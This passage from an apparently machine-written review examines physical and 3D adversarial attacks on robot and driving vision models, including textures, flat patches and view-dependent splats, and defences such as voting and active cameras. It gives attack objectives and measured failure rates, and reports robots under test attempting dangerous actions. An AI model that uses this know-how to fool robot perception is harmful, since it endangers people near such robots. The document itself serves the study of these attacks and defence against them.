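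The unaltered car scores a perfect 1 and 10 on these scales, which suggests that the model's ordinary answer served as the reference. Such a score would measure how much an attack changes the answer, not whether the answer is correct. If Dolphins misjudged a scene without any attack, the score would not reflect the mistake, and a texture that corrected it would look like a successful attack.

### Textures on the objects a robot handles

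*Tex3D*, by Chen and colleagues, reports the most detailed results on a system that uses language. It tested attacks on four vision-language-action models (OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and π0.5) in LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects. The attacker knew the model and changed the texture of the object the robot had to handle.

The attack looks for surface colours *c* that change the robot's movements as much as possible:

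$$\max_{c}\;\sum_{t} w_t\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big\|\pi(O_{t,m}(c),\,\ell)-a^{*}_{t,m}\big\|$$

Here π is the VLA, ℓ is the instruction, and *O*ₜ,ₘ(*c*) is the picture at time *t* from the *m*-th sampled view. The VLA would choose the movement *a*\*ₜ,ₘ if the object looked normal.

The weight *w*ₜ is higher at important moments, rather than for particular viewpoints. It rises when an image encoder's output changes quickly between successive pictures or when the rate of change jumps. In one example, the weight was 0.20 at the start, 0.37 while the arm reached for the object and 0.90 as the gripper closed on it. On OpenVLA, the attack with this weighting made 88.1% of tasks fail, compared with 82.1% for equal weights and 73.7% for random ones.

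#### From one frame to the whole movement

Chen and colleagues tested two improvements, separately and together. The first optimises the texture over the whole movement instead of a single frame. The second sets colours only at the corner points of the object's mesh and blends them in between, which gives a smoother texture. The table shows average failure rates across the four groups of tasks under the untargeted attack.

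| | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 24.1% | 4.7% | 4.6% | 2.8% |
| Random noise on the object | 31.1% | 6.5% | 10.7% | 7.4% |
| Optimised for one frame | 69.0% | 63.5% | 52.6% | 45.4% |
| Smoother texture only | 75.5% | 68.3% | 57.7% | 51.2% |
| Whole movement only | 82.9% | 72.1% | 63.0% | 58.3% |
| Both (*Tex3D*) | 88.1% | 76.0% | 71.8% | 69.3% |
| Attack gain of *Tex3D* | 64.0 points | 71.3 points | 67.2 points | 66.5 points |

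Optimising over the whole movement added 9 to 14 points to the single-frame attack, about twice as much as the smoother texture did. The two changes together added 12.5 points on OpenVLA-OFT and 23.9 on π0.5.

Perhaps more surprisingly, a single frame accounts for 64% to 82% of the full attack's gain, depending on the model. Without EOT, Yuan and Zhang's flat patches had almost no effect outside their anchor view. But those patches had to produce a particular label, whereas any error during a long task can make a robot fail. OpenVLA also normally receives images from one fixed camera in LIBERO tasks, so its view of the object may not change much until the gripper picks it up. The single-frame result is therefore weak evidence that the attack tolerates a moving camera.

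The attack's best-known result is a 96.7% failure rate for OpenVLA in simulation, on the "Spatial" tasks, which depend on where objects are. OpenVLA failed 15.6% of the same tasks without an attack, so the attack added 81.1 percentage points. The texture here was meant to steer the arm towards movements chosen by the attacker, but the 96.7% ASR counts every failed task, whether or not the arm went where the attacker wanted. In a separate measurement, the arm's movements were close to the chosen ones on average. They matched most closely on OpenVLA and least closely on π0.5.

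#### Flat patches and textures when the camera moves

Chen and colleagues also compared their texture, applied to a solid object, with an existing flat-patch attack on VLAs. From the original camera position, the patch was stronger and made the robot fail every time. The robot's failure rate with the patch fell to 67.4% when they changed the camera angle and to 63.4% when they rotated the objects. With the texture, the failure rate stayed between 80.8% and 88.1% throughout.

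They then 3D-printed ordinary and adversarial objects for a real Franka robot arm with a single colour camera, and shifted the objects' positions. The adversarial objects caused failure in 66.8–67.6% of trials, the flat patch in 40.8–50.8%, and a flat patch prepared with EOT in 49.8–56.6%. Each task had 100 trials, so the decimals suggest averages over five tasks, or 500 trials, which would put the margin of error at about 4 points. If so, the gap of at least 10 points between the objects and the best patches is unlikely to be chance.

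This is the best evidence so far that the advantage of solid objects extends to vision-language models, and the only physical evidence among these three attacks. But the comparison is less well matched than the one between Lee and colleagues' slab and bottle. The texture was on the object the robot had to grasp, where it could disturb the most important frames, while the patch was a separate pattern made with a different method. In the physical test, EOT also restored part of the patch's lost effect, and a patch optimised over the whole movement might regain more.

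The texture probably gets some of its strength from fairly coarse colours. Compressing the pictures, blurring them, adding noise or reducing the number of colours barely helped OpenVLA, which still failed about 87% of the time. Mild blur removes fine detail first, so the attack can't depend much on that detail. This should also help the texture work at a distance, though blurring a finished picture only roughly imitates moving the camera further away.

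### Failures that happen without an attack

In the *Tex3D* results, raw failure rates can overstate the attack's effect. OpenVLA has the highest failure rate under attack, at 88.1%, but the lowest attack gain, at 64.0 points, because it already fails in nearly a quarter of tasks without the attack. On the longest tasks, the texture raises its failure rate from 45.4% to 90.9%, so about half of the final rate was there before the attack.

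However, the attack gain is also biased, because it can't exceed the share of tasks that the robot would complete without an attack. For OpenVLA, the maximum gain is 75.9 points, and the texture achieved 84% of that, compared with 75% for OpenVLA-OFT, 70% for π0 and 68% for π0.5. By this measure, OpenVLA is again the most vulnerable model. The no-attack rate should therefore appear next to both numbers, as it does in Chen and colleagues' main results.

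Changes of viewpoint make the problem worse, because a VLA trained with its camera in one place may fail if the camera moves, even with only ordinary objects in view. Chen and colleagues report raw failure rates in their comparison with flat patches. If OpenVLA would have failed half of the tasks from the new camera angles anyway, the patch's 67.4% failure rate would be an increase of only 17 points, and the texture's 80.8–88.1% an increase of 31 to 38. The texture would keep the same lead over the patch, but both attacks would be much less powerful than they seem.

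*Agent-OBJ* (2026) describes an attack that generates whole 3D objects from text prompts to mislead driving systems that combine cameras with LiDAR, which measures distance with laser light. These systems are not VLMs, but the study also tested harmless objects made by the same generator, a control that most studies of attacks on VLMs lack. Even the harmless objects caused failures in 5% of cases on the camera measure and 20% on the measure that involves LiDAR. For objects optimised against the camera alone, the rates were 78% and 23%. The 3-point increase on the second measure is about the size of the reported uncertainty.

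The attacks on language-based systems deal with ordinary failures in different ways:

| Study | Comparison without the attack | What it still leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Tasks that do not involve the altered object | Failures from the same views with the original object |
| Kong and colleagues | The model's answers about the unaltered car | Whether those answers were right |
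| Chen and colleagues | The same tasks with ordinary and randomly coloured objects | Failures at each changed camera angle |

### Which generations of models have researchers tested?

The three 3D attacks were tested on models released between 2021 and 2025: CLIP (2021), LSeg (2022), navigation agents built on such models (2023 and 2024), Dolphins, OpenVLA and π0 (2024), and OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 (2025). None of the attacks covers a model released in 2026. The newest model, π0.5, was the most resistant VLA in Chen and colleagues' tests but still failed 69.3% of tasks, so one generation of progress did not remove the weakness.

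Attacks on today's commercial models would also have to work without access to their weights. Textures made for OpenVLA made its close relative OpenVLA-OFT fail an average of 67% of tasks, but the rate was only 40% on π0 and 32% on π0.5. Textures made for π0 and π0.5 reached 71.8% and 69.3%. An attacker who had to guess the model would thus lose about half the effect, and perhaps more against a model as different as GPT-6 Astra or Claude.

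Robots run by newer models have failed in tests of other kinds. Antipov (2026), in *Одно мутное пятно на камере — и робот с ИИ хватается за нож*, a Russian news article, describes RoboSpoof, a test by the group Robocurve. Five models took turns controlling a real two-armed robot with three cameras: OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Each received five dangerous instructions that it should have refused, such as pouring water into a toaster or stabbing an object that turned out to be a baby doll. (The containers were empty and the power was off.)

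The researchers altered the camera's pictures before they reached the model. They left the real objects alone and used no adversarial patches or 3D adversarial objects. In one condition they blurred every picture. In another they replaced the dangerous objects in the pictures with harmless ones, so that the doll appeared as an apple and the toaster as a saucepan.

| Pictures sent to the model | Dangerous attempts out of 300 | Rate | Increase over normal pictures |
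|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 81 | 27% | – |
| Blurred | 263 | 88% | 61 points |
| Digitally altered | 291 | 97% | 70 points |

Blurred images led to almost as many dangerous attempts as images altered to deceive the models. The models often refused when they could recognize the danger, but proceeded when they could not tell what the image showed. Gemini 4 Argon was the most cautious, making dangerous attempts in 45% of the blurred trials, compared with 97–100% for the other four models. Its rate rose to 85% with altered images.

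An attacker who can replace a camera's pictures has far more power than one who can only leave an object on a table, so the 97% does not predict how well a 3D adversarial object would work on these models. The blurred condition is more useful here because it shows that a current model can behave dangerously when a picture merely lacks detail, as it might for a small or distant object. A test of an adversarial object on such a robot would therefore need an ordinary object at the same distance and angle as a control.

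Current models also make mistakes with clear pictures. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) had five recent Claude models control a simulated robot in six everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved well when they only read a description of the situation, but often misunderstood their surroundings when controlling the robot. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to bring out failures, so this rate is weak evidence about ordinary use. But because the model made the mistake that often without an attack, a 30% success rate for an adversarial object in the same room would not show that the object had any effect.

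## Why a 3D attack succeeds from some views and not others

A 3D adversarial object rarely works equally well from every side, even against the exact model it was designed to fool, because EOT optimises only the average over the sampled views. Occlusion, lighting and clutter weaken the attack further from some views, but its success would vary by view even without them.

### Conflicts between views

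Opposite sides of an object can carry separate patterns. Neighbouring views share much of the same surface, however, and the best colours for one view may be bad for another. Suppose the attacker samples two views, and *g*₁ and *g*₂ are the gradients of their losses with respect to the texture. A small step of size η against the average gradient changes the loss in the first view by about

$$\Delta L_1 \approx -\frac{\eta}{2}\left(\lVert g_1\rVert^{2} + g_1\cdot g_2\right)$$

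If the gradients for two views, *g*₁ and *g*₂, point the same way, a small EOT step along their average strengthens the attack in both views. But if *g*₁ has length 1, *g*₂ has length 3 and the angle between them is 120 degrees, then *g*₁ · *g*₂ is −1.5. The change in the first view is proportional to |*g*₁|² + *g*₁ · *g*₂ = 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the step weakens the attack there. For the second view the same calculation gives 9 − 1.5 = 7.5, so the average still improves. EOT will therefore weaken the attack in a view where the colours have little influence if the same step helps enough in another.

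An attacker who cares about the worst view can give it more weight, as Kong and colleagues did with low camera angles on their camouflaged car. Lee and colleagues dealt with a similar conflict between two parts of their loss, one for the gripper's movement and one for the network's attention. When the gradients of these parts opposed each other, Lee and colleagues removed the opposing component before changing the texture. They did not do this for conflicts between views.

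EOT also doesn't guarantee success from poses outside the sampled range. Lee and colleagues optimised their mustard bottle for a gripper with one wrist camera, then tested it on a gripper with two. The share of trials in which the gripper went to the bottle fell from 79.1% to 63.3%, while the share in which it missed the soup can barely changed, from 81.1% to 78.9%. The new viewpoints may not fully explain the drop, because a policy that takes two images as input must differ somewhat from one that takes a single image.

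### Near views and far views

Different details of a texture matter at near and far views, so Lee and colleagues optimised the texture in five stages, moving gradually from far views to near ones. The table shows how often the gripper went to the bottle from each starting distance. The last column shows how much this far-first texture changed the gripper's movement in a single step, in the researchers' own units.

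| Starting distance | Far views first | No order | Near views first | Change in movement, far first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25–36 cm | 61.60% | 56.00% | 54.40% | 0.53 |
| 36–47 cm | 76.60% | 69.20% | 59.20% | 0.51 |
| 47–58 cm | 82.20% | 73.80% | 67.40% | 0.45 |
| 58–69 cm | 84.20% | 75.00% | 64.80% | 0.40 |
| 69–80 cm | 97.40% | 94.60% | 89.40% | 0.35 |
| Average | 80.36% | 73.72% | 67.04% | 0.45 |

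Starting the optimisation with far views gave the best result at every distance. The near-first texture did worst even when the gripper started far away, even though its last stage of optimisation was on far views. A gripper that starts 75 cm away passes through all the shorter distances, so even the bottom row is partly a test of near views.

Each cell is based on 500 episodes, so most of the gaps between columns are too large to be chance. But Lee and colleagues report only one set of figures for each order, and a second optimisation run might produce somewhat different textures.

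### Why a distant start helped the attack

With the far-first texture, Lee and colleagues found that targeted success rose from 61.60% for the nearest starting positions to 97.40% for the furthest. Kong and colleagues found the opposite in driving, where success fell as the camera moved away from the car. The measures differ, however, because Kong and colleagues scored a model's answers about pictures taken at a given distance, while Lee and colleagues scored the outcome of a whole approach that began at that distance.

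The last column of the table supports this reading. In a single step, the bottle disturbed the gripper's movement about a third less from the furthest starting positions than from the nearest. The effect on each picture therefore probably weakened with distance, much as it did in driving, but the gripper was more likely to end up at the bottle.

Geometry suggests two reasons. Suppose the can is straight ahead and the bottle stands 20 cm to one side of it. From 30 cm away, the gripper has to turn 34 degrees to head for the bottle instead. From 75 cm away, it has to turn only 15 degrees, and it has more steps in which small errors can add up. The bottle is also more likely to be in the picture from farther away, because a camera with a 60-degree field of view covers a strip about 35 cm wide at 30 cm and 87 cm wide at 75 cm.

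Long approaches also seem easier to spoil in general. Lee and colleagues tested a texture meant only to disturb the gripper. It changed the gripper's movements very little, yet the gripper missed the can in 34.4% of the trials that started furthest away, compared with 8–15% of the others. None of the tests separates these explanations. Researchers could do so by showing the network single pictures from fixed distances and measuring the direction in which it would move.

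### When the object leaves the picture

The untargeted texture, meant only to disturb the gripper, failed almost completely as an attack, with only one of 2,500 episodes ending at the bottle. Lee and colleagues attribute the failure to the bottle leaving the camera's field of view, after which the gripper recovered. This is plausible, but the texture may simply have been weak all along. The average change in movement was 0.04 with this texture and 0.45 with the targeted one, and a strong effect that lasted only a few frames could also produce such a low average.

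When an adversarial texture causes a robot to move its camera towards it, the texture continues to appear large and close to the centre of the image. If it causes the robot to move the camera away, the attack soon stops working because the camera no longer has a suitable view of the texture.

### Shapes that hide part of themselves

For any convex body (one without hollows or protruding limbs), the average footprint over all directions is a quarter of the surface area, as it was for the cube. For a body with legs, a neck or a deep groove, the average is less than a quarter because some parts block the view of others.

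The hidden parts are hard to use for an attack. If a long groove is as deep as it is wide, the middle of its floor is visible through an angle of only 53 degrees across the groove, compared with 180 degrees for a point on a flat surface. Fewer sampled poses show the floor, so its colours are optimised less, and fewer cameras see them in the finished object.

This may help explain why Lee and colleagues' dog and duck had lower targeted success (60.0% and 63.2%) than the bottle. Total failures were also lower for the dog (65.8%) and duck (68.3%) than for the bottle (81.1%). Another possible explanation is that the bottle resembles the soup can.

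Their later tests offer a rough check on that second explanation. They made adversarial cubes and cylinders for two settings. The robot had to reach the soup can in the first and a cube-shaped object in the second. If resemblance to the target mattered a lot, the cylinder should have done better in the first setting and the cube in the second. In simulation, the cylinder did slightly better in both, with 76.2% against 71.6% in the first and 75.4% against 72.8% in the second. All four figures are well above those for the dog and the duck, which fits the idea that simple convex shapes make better adversarial objects, but the support is weak because the settings differed in other ways.

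Lee and colleagues also built physical versions of the cubes and cylinders and tested them on a Fetch robot with a wrist camera. The robot went to the adversarial object in 50–73% of trials. With 30 trials for each combination, the differences between the two shapes could be due to chance.

### A different model

A texture that works from many sides on one model may work from fewer on another. The attack is most likely to keep working from views where it succeeded by a wide margin, and may fail from those where it barely succeeded. Lee and colleagues did not report transfer by viewing angle, but their overall results show that the attack succeeded less often on other models.

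| Network | Went to the bottle | Missed the can | Share of misses that ended at the bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 (used for optimisation) | 79.08% | 81.12% | 97% |
| ResNet34 | 71.20% | 78.32% | 91% |
| VGG16 | 59.68% | 70.08% | 85% |
| Inception-v3 | 56.68% | 70.28% | 81% |

On the less similar networks, as at steep angles, the texture's control over where the gripper went fell faster than its ability to make the gripper miss, so it more often disrupted the gripper's aim without attracting it.

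Results on vision-language-action models are harder to reconcile. *UniTexture* (Dai, Dai and colleagues, 2026) optimised one texture for a plate or a bowl to push the robot arm upwards in all ten tasks of a LIBERO suite. Textures made for OpenVLA had almost no effect on π0.5, which still completed 92–97% of its tasks. But textures made for π0.5 lowered OpenVLA's success rate to an average of 46%, close to the 41% with textures made for OpenVLA itself.

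Dai and colleagues attribute this imbalance to OpenVLA's sensitivity to unfamiliar colours. Random noise on the same objects lowered its average success from 78% to 66%, about a third of the drop caused by its own adversarial textures. π0.5 hardly reacted to noise.

Chen and colleagues' earlier results do not show the same imbalance. After subtracting failures without an attack, textures made for π0 raised OpenVLA's failure rate by 28 percentage points, and textures made for OpenVLA raised π0's by 35. The raw failure rates, 52% for OpenVLA and 40% for π0, make OpenVLA look like the easier target because it fails more often without an attack. Textures made for OpenVLA also harmed π0.5 far more than in Dai and colleagues' tests. Chen and colleagues optimised a separate texture for each task, which may have produced stronger patterns than one texture shared between ten tasks.

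### Errors that do no harm

Dai and colleagues also found that an attack can change a model's movements without making the robot fail. Both textures shifted π0.5's movements upwards, on average, in all ten tasks of the Spatial suite. But success varied a lot between tasks, and with the plate it fell to zero in two of them.

The direction of the push mattered even more. The researchers made six textures for the plate, each meant to move the arm in a different direction. π0.5 completed only 33% of tasks with the upward texture, 38–68% with the four horizontal ones, and 91% with the downward one. The researchers suggest that a downward push often matches the movement the robot was about to make, since it has to reach down to its objects anyway. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the downward texture also had the weakest effect on the movements themselves.

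An attack that seems to fail from one side may still have disturbed the model, but with an error in a harmless direction. Success rates alone are not enough to tell this case from one where the texture had no effect.

### A car that changes with the direction of view

All these attacks try to make an object that works from every side, and they partly fail. *3D Gaussian Splat Vulnerabilities* (Hull, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack called CLOAK that deliberately makes a digital car look different from different directions.

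The car is a Gaussian splatting model, made of soft coloured blobs like the digital scenes that Yuan and Zhang used. Each blob stores its colour as a function of the viewing direction **v**:

$$c(\mathbf{v}) = \sum_j k_j\,Y_j(\mathbf{v})$$

The *Y*ⱼ are fixed functions that vary smoothly over a sphere, and the software learns the coefficients *k*ⱼ from pictures. This lets a digital scene reproduce reflections and highlights, which move when the camera does. It also lets someone who controls the training pictures store several appearances in one object.

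Hull and colleagues rendered a car from 210 directions. The car looked normal in 110 of the pictures, had the texture of a road in 80 from overhead, and had the texture of a stop sign in 20 from behind. After it was trained on all of them, the digital car looked ordinary from most sides at ground level and blended into the road from above. The detector YOLOv8 missed it in 78 of the 80 overhead views.

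YOLOv8 also missed the car in 30 of the 110 normal views, so the attack probably accounts for only part of the 97.5%. The right comparison would be with an unaltered car seen from above, but Hull and colleagues give no figure for that.

An ordinary matte object can't do this. A perfectly matte surface scatters light evenly, so the brightness of a point is

$$L = \frac{\rho E}{\pi}$$

where *E* is the light that reaches the point and ρ the share that it reflects. The viewing direction does not appear in the formula. A point on a matte car's bonnet has the same colour from above as from the front, so painting it like a road for one camera paints it like a road for the other. The two cameras can receive different pictures only because they see different parts of the car, or the same parts at different tilts. Mirrors, iridescent paint and ridged prints do change with direction, but most physical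 attacks use ordinary printing or paint.

CLOAK therefore mainly threatens systems that train or run in digital scenes. It is not evidence that a printed object could show a different pattern to each camera.

### What a majority vote can do

If an attack works from some views and not others, a system could look several times and take a vote. Lu and colleagues proposed this in 2017 for a car approaching a stop sign. Suppose an attack works in a share *p* of views, and a system decides by majority over nine of them. If the nine results are independent, the attack wins with probability

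$$P = \sum_{k=5}^{9}\binom{9}{k}\,p^{k}(1-p)^{9-k}$$

This is about 27% for *p* = 40% and about 73% for *p* = 60%. With 25 views instead of nine, the figures become 15% and 85%. Voting therefore helps only if the attack fails in most views. If the attack succeeds in most views, voting makes it more likely to succeed.

This assumes that the error is the same in every misclassified view. An untargeted attack may cause a different error in each view. If 40% of the votes go to the right label and the rest split evenly between three wrong ones, the right label still wins when the most common answer is chosen. Written words are harder for a vote to correct, since they can be read the same way in many views.

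Treating successive pictures as independent is the less realistic assumption. A camera that records 30 pictures per second and moves sideways at 10 cm per second, half a metre from an object, changes its direction of view by about 0.4 degrees between pictures. Nine successive pictures cover only 3 degrees and show almost the same surface at almost the same tilt, so an attack that works in the first will probably work in the other eight. If the results of any two pictures have a correlation of ρ, the average of nine carries about as much information as 9/(1 + 8ρ) independent pictures, which is 1.2 when ρ is 0.8.

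When a system takes a majority vote across several views, camera placement can matter more than the number of cameras. Suppose an attack works from one continuous 144-degree sector around an object, which is 40% of a full circle. Nine neighbouring frames from a random direction are nearly always all inside or all outside the sector, so the attack wins the vote about 40% of the time, which is about as often as it would fool a single frame. Nine cameras spaced evenly around the object are 40 degrees apart, so only three or four of them can be in the sector, and the attack never wins. But if the sector covers 60% of the circle, five or six of these cameras are always inside it, and the attack always wins.

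Many systems also combine information from their cameras before the final step. Some driving systems merge the pictures from all the cameras into a single map of the scene from above and detect vehicles on that map. *SABER* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) attacked detectors of this kind, which are not VLMs, with a 3D adversarial object placed beside a car. It optimised the object to disturb the shared map, so that real vehicles disappeared from it and false ones appeared elsewhere. In such a system, an error from one camera can spread to parts of the scene that other cameras also cover, and there are no separate detections from those cameras to weigh against it.

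### Robots with two cameras

Some VLAs take one picture from a fixed camera and another from the robot's wrist. *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) compared models with one and two cameras. Its attack, EDPA, disturbs the output of the model's image encoder with a flat patch that covers about 5% of the picture. The failure rates are averages over the four LIBERO suites.

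| Model | Cameras | No patch | Random patch | EDPA | Attack gain | Gain as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 1 | 25.3% | 46.7% | 100% | 74.7 points | 100% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 2 | 2.8% | 14.3% | 64.8% | 62.0 points | 64% |
| π0 | 2 | 14.7% | 19.4% | 46.1% | 31.4 points | 37% |

The attack worked less well on the models with two cameras. The extra view may have helped, but Xu and colleagues point out that the models also differ in other ways. They suspect that OpenVLA's image encoder relies too much on the appearance of robot arms, because most of its training pictures came from cameras that always had an arm in view. Many of the patches look a little like robot arms. OpenVLA-OFT inherited this encoder and was only later trained on wrist-camera pictures, while π0 was trained on them from the start. This would explain why the results for OpenVLA-OFT and π0 were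 so different even though both models use the same number of cameras.

The test also doesn't show whether one object can mislead two cameras at once. Xu and colleagues could not work out in real time where the same patch would appear in both pictures, so they inserted a separate patch directly into each picture, and neither patch had to work from two directions.

Dai and colleagues address that question more directly. They rendered the same plate or bowl into both of the camera images that π0.5 receives, with the right position and size in each. Success on the Spatial tasks fell from 99% to 33% with the plate and 40% with the bowl. On the Goal tasks, it fell from 97% to 77% with the plate and 72% with the bowl. The average loss was 42.5 points, compared with 40.8 for OpenVLA, which received only the fixed camera's image.

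A second camera therefore gave no clear protection when the attacker optimised one texture for both. The comparison also involves two different models, with 100 episodes per setting. A better test would show the adversarial texture to only one of π0.5's cameras at a time and the ordinary object to the other. If the robot recovered in either case, it would be relying on agreement between the two images. If it failed whenever the wrist camera saw the texture, the fixed camera would be adding little protection.

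### Cameras that move to get a better view

A system that controls its own camera can look for more informative views instead of accepting whichever ones it gets. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024) tried this with face recognition in *Embodied Active Defense*. An attacker put an adversarial patch, covering 8% of the picture, on a simulated 3D face so that the system would mistake one person for another. The defence could move the camera around the face for up to four steps and combine what it recorded.

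Three of the attack methods didn't account for changes in 3D viewpoint. A fourth, Face3DAdv, averaged over 3D viewpoints within 15 degrees of the front. The table shows how often each kind of attack succeeded.

| Defence | Three methods without 3D views | Face3DAdv |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99–100% | 89% or 98% (the paper gives both) |
| Random views, simple combination | 4–8% | 77% |
| Random views, learned combination | 18–22% | 31% |
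| Learned movement and combination | 3–7% | 11% |
| The same, also trained on random patches | 3–5% | 7% |

Random camera movement was enough to stop the patches that depended on one viewpoint. It did little against Face3DAdv, presumably because that attack still worked in most of the views and so determined the combined result, as we would expect for a strong attack from the voting example.

Learning how to combine the pictures helped most against Face3DAdv, lowering the attack's success rate from 77% to 31%. Learning where to point the camera lowered it by about 20 more points. Against the other three methods, the learned combination did worse than the simple one until the system also learned where to point the camera.

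Wu and colleagues found the defence less effective outside face recognition. In simulated street scenes with patches on billboards, the attacks lowered the average precision of the detector Mask R-CNN from 46.6 to between 30.6 and 34.2. The moving camera raised it to about 39, recovering roughly half of the loss.

The first version of the defence also tended to waste steps. It always chose the view that promised the largest immediate drop in uncertainty, and it often returned to places where it had already been. Such a repeated view adds little, just like a neighbouring frame in a vote. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense*, trained a successor by trial and error over as many as 16 steps. At each step *t*, the system receives the reward

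$$r_t = L_{t-1} - \gamma L_t$$

where *L*ₜ is the error of its prediction after that step and γ sets how much later steps count. It therefore earns more when a new view improves the prediction, and it can learn to accept a dull view now if that leads to a better one later.

The successor did no better than the original against Face3DAdv, which succeeded in 7.4% of cases instead of 7.2%. It helped more when people tried to avoid recognition and the attacker designed the patch with the defence in mind, reducing the worst-case success of those attacks from 22.1% to 14.4%. Yang and colleagues also confirmed that random movement didn't help against Face3DAdv, even with more steps. In these face tests, they limited how far the camera could turn so that it couldn't defeat the attack by moving until the patch was out of sight. A real camera might be able to do that.

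They then tested scanned 3D objects with a Swin Transformer image classifier. The attacker changed part of the object's texture and optimised it over many 3D views. The camera could move up to 90 degrees to either side and from level to directly overhead. The defence lowered the attack's success rate from 96.2% to 4.3%. When the attacker optimised against both the defence and the classifier, 29.0% of attacks succeeded, compared with at least 45.1% for the other defences they tried.

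These results are encouraging, but the altered area covered only about a fifth of the object's outline from the front, so a camera that moved around the object could find plenty of ordinary surface. Yang and colleagues did not test a bottle with an adversarial texture on every side, which has no such surface. Their systems also moved the camera to identify an object, while a robot usually moves it to do a job. In Lee and colleagues' tests, the network under attack also steered the camera, and it moved the camera towards the bottle.

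## How occlusion, lighting and background disturb 3D attacks

Besides camera movement, changes in the scene can disturb a 3D adversarial attack. Something may block the camera's view of the object, the lighting may change how the object looks, or the background may affect the model's output more than the adversarial pattern does. Together, these effects are called scene interference.

A simple formula shows where each of them comes in. For every pixel and colour channel, the brightness is roughly

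$$I = M\rho E + (1-M)B$$

where *M* is 1 if the pixel shows the object's surface and 0 if it doesn't, ρ is the share of light that the surface reflects, *E* is the light that reaches it, and *B* is the brightness of whatever else the camera sees. An obstacle changes some of the ones in *M* to zeros and so removes part of the pattern. Lamps and shadows change *E*, and with it the pattern's colours. Clutter changes *B*, which leaves the pattern intact but gives the network other features to respond to. Printing and materials change ρ, so the object no longer has the colours that the attacker optimised.

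Light is a bigger problem for solid objects than for flat ones. A distant lamp lights a flat patch evenly, and the camera's automatic exposure can correct much of the change in brightness. On a cube, the same lamp may shine on one side at 20 degrees from the perpendicular and on the next side at 70 degrees. The first side receives 2.7 times as much light, which changes the relative brightness of the two halves of the pattern. *Flexible Physical Camouflage Generation Based on a Differential Approach* criticises attacks that imitate lighting by adjusting a finished picture, because this ignores the object's shape. Its method varies the light and the material inside the renderer.

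### Real-robot trials with obstacles and changing light

Lee and colleagues tested all four kinds of interference on their Fetch robot, whose policy takes no language instructions. They had already varied the simulator's lighting while optimising the textures. The goal was again a soup can in the first setting and a cube-shaped object in the second. A trial counted as a targeted success if the gripper came within 10 cm of the adversarial object and no other object was closer.

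| Condition | First setting: went to it | First setting: missed the goal | Second setting: went to it | Second setting: missed the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube, normal conditions | 60.00% | 73.33% | 50.00% | 60.00% |
| Cylinder, normal conditions | 73.33% | 76.67% | 53.33% | 63.33% |
| Steady bright light | 53.33–56.67% | 73.33% | 50.00–53.33% | 66.67% |
| Steady dim light | 50.33–53.33% | 66.67–70.00% | 46.67–50.00% | 60.00–63.33% |
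| Object moved during the trial | 46.67% | 60.00% | 40.00% | 50.00% |
| 40–70% of the object hidden | 43.33% | 56.67% | 36.67% | 50.00% |
| Changing light from a monitor | 36.67% | 50.00% | 33.33% | 50.00% |

The first two rows are based on 30 trials per cell. Lee and colleagues don't report the number of trials for the other rows, but it was probably 30 there too, because all but one of the percentages are multiples of 1/30. The exception, 50.33% for one level of dim light, is probably a misprint.

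If there were 30 trials, the 43.33% for the partly hidden object means 13 successes. The true rates *p* that fit this result at 95% confidence are those for which

$$\left|\frac{13}{30}-p\right| \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{30}}$$

or about 27% to 61%. The results also don't show whether the hidden object was the cube or the cylinder. If it was the cube, targeted success fell by 17 points, which could easily be chance. If it was the cylinder, it fell by 30 points, which probably wasn't.

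Across the two settings combined, the gripper went to the partly hidden object in 24 of 60 trials (40%) and to the fully visible cubes and cylinders in 71 of 120 (59%). If hiding the object made no difference, a gap this large would occur less than 2% of the time. Under changing light, the rate was 35%, and the evidence for a real drop is stronger than for partial hiding. Under steady dim or bright light, the rate was about 52%, a drop that could be due to chance. These are rough estimates, because the trials reused the same few objects and may have shared starting positions.

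Obstacles and changing light also made the robot reach its proper goal more often. In the first setting, it did so in 43% of trials when the object was partly hidden and 50% under changing light, compared with 23–27% in normal conditions. The interference therefore disrupted the attack more than the robot's policy.

The occlusion test has two complications. An obstacle in front of the adversarial object may have been closer to the gripper than the object was, in which case the scoring rule would have counted a successful lure as a failure. But the camera was on the robot's wrist and may have got a better view past the obstacle as the gripper moved, so the object may not have stayed 40–70% hidden for the whole trial.

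### Smaller losses in simulation

In simulation, Lee and colleagues changed the conditions around their mustard bottle and found much smaller losses.

| Simulated condition | Went to the bottle | Missed the can |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 79.08% | 81.12% |
| Varied background | 77.91% | 85.64% |
| Bright light | 77.04% | 84.70% |
| Image noise | 75.57% | 80.41% |
| Dim light | 67.80% | 72.20% |

The paper describes the losses as minimal, which is fair except in dim light, where targeted success fell by 11 points. With bright light or a new background, the gripper went to the bottle slightly less often but missed the can more often. The unfamiliar conditions, rather than the bottle, may have caused the extra misses, but there is no test without the bottle to confirm this.

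These simulated tests used a different object and did not include occlusion or lighting changes during a trial, the two conditions that mattered most on the real robot. So the comparison doesn't show that the simulator underestimates a particular kind of interference.

A better comparison is between the same cubes and cylinders in simulation and on the real robot under normal conditions. In the first setting, targeted success fell from 71.60% in simulation to 60.00% on the real robot for the cube, and from 76.20% to 73.33% for the cylinder. In the second setting, it fell by about 22 points for each. Simulation therefore overestimated success on the real robot even without obstacles. Lee and colleagues attribute the gap to lighting, shadows and print quality.

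### Adversarial objects in traffic

Li and colleagues measured occlusion on a much larger scale in recordings from cars with six cameras. As before, the adversarial object stood beside a vehicle. They attacked BEVDet, BEVDet4D and BEVFormer, detectors that merge the pictures from all the cameras into one map.

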